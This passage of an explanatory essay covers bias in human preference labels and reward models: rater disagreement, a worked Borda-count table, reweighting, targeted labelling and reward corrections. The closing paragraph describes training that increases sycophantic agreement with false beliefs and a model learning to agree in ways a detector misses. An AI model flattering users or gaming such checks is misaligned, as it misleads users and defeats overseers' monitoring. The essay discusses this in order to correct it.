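Some preference labels are plainly wrong, such as a vote for the answer that 45 divided by 9 is 22.5. Others differ because people want different things. In the hate speech data that Mehrotra and colleagues used, Muslim immigrants in Britain and a control group labelled tweets about Brexit. One group called 21% of its sampled tweets hate speech and the other 5%. The model's error rate did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a large difference in opinion does not necessarily make a model less accurate for one group.

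When groups disagree, a standard reward model combines their answers by a rule that goes unnoticed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof that averaging over unrecorded differences between raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Sixty per cent of raters rank the direct answer first, the warm answer second and the evasive answer last. The rest rank the warm answer first, the evasive answer second and the direct answer last.

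| Answer | Against direct | Against warm | Against evasive | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the warm answer gets the highest score, even though most raters think the direct one is best. If the developer never collects the evasive answer, the direct one does. No rater has made a mistake in either case, and neither result is the true preference of the whole group. The developer's choice of which answers to sample can therefore determine which raters' preferred answer scores highest.

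An alternative to using a single label is to estimate each group's preferences separately, as Mehrotra and colleagues do by reporting one average per group. A developer still has to choose which groups to distinguish and whose preferences should govern a particular answer. Preferences also vary within a group. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Replies in standard English may therefore be what some of these users want, but a reward model that scores the dialect lower for everybody doesn't let them choose between the two.

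### Repairs for each cause

If the raters are unrepresentative, the developer can recruit different ones. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes the HUMAINE project, which recruits raters by demographic group and weights their answers to match census figures for the United States and Britain. Like reweighting loan files, this would not correct biased judgements. If every group disliked a dialect, for example, the weighted ratings would still reflect that dislike.

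If raters are linked to their prompts, the developer can assign prompts at random. This would break the connection between experts and rare diseases, and people with a false belief would no longer rate most of the answers to it. However, a stranger may not know what the person who asked needed. For example, a healthy rater might prefer a blunt answer that a frightened patient would not. As a compromise, the developer could let people rate answers to their own prompts and also send a random share of those prompts to other raters, which would show how much the link matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters for their reasons and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. Such pairs would supply the combinations that ordinary data lack.

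Correcting biased judgements requires new labels from people who understand the texts, which for a dialect means its speakers. Where an AI model does most of the rating, a developer can spend a limited budget for human labels on the groups whose views the model predicts worst. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this by training a second model to predict where the AI's errors would be largest. For politeness ratings, their method collected a third more labels from people aged 50 or over than random sampling did, and the error in that group's average rating fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. For offensiveness ratings, however, the average error across age groups was 6.0 points with their method, compared with 3.9 with random sampling. The method helps the worst-served group but makes estimates for the others somewhat less accurate, and it offers no advantage when errors are the same in every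 group.

When raters genuinely disagree, the reward model needs to take account of who is rating. In the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, separate outputs for each objective improved accuracy as long as the training data included some mismatched examples. Telling a model whose views to represent works less well. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompts describing the group were not enough to fix this. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, such a description sometimes made the estimates much worse, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's error on offensiveness from 29 to 48 percentage points.

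Developers can also correct the reward itself during training. Demir and colleagues compared four ways to do so. The most successful one takes the answers written for one group, changes the words that refer to the group, and scores them under the same prompt as the answers written for the other group. Any difference in the average scores must then come from the answers, and training penalises it. This method kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of the gaps between groups, but none of the four methods stopped that growth.

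For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement with a false belief. When m₁ is greater than m₀, the developer subtracts (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing answer. They have not tested the penalty in full training, and it needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. A language model trained to score well might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. If strained raters are the cause of a bias, shorter shifts and less exposure to distressing material might reduce it at the source and would also be good for the raters.
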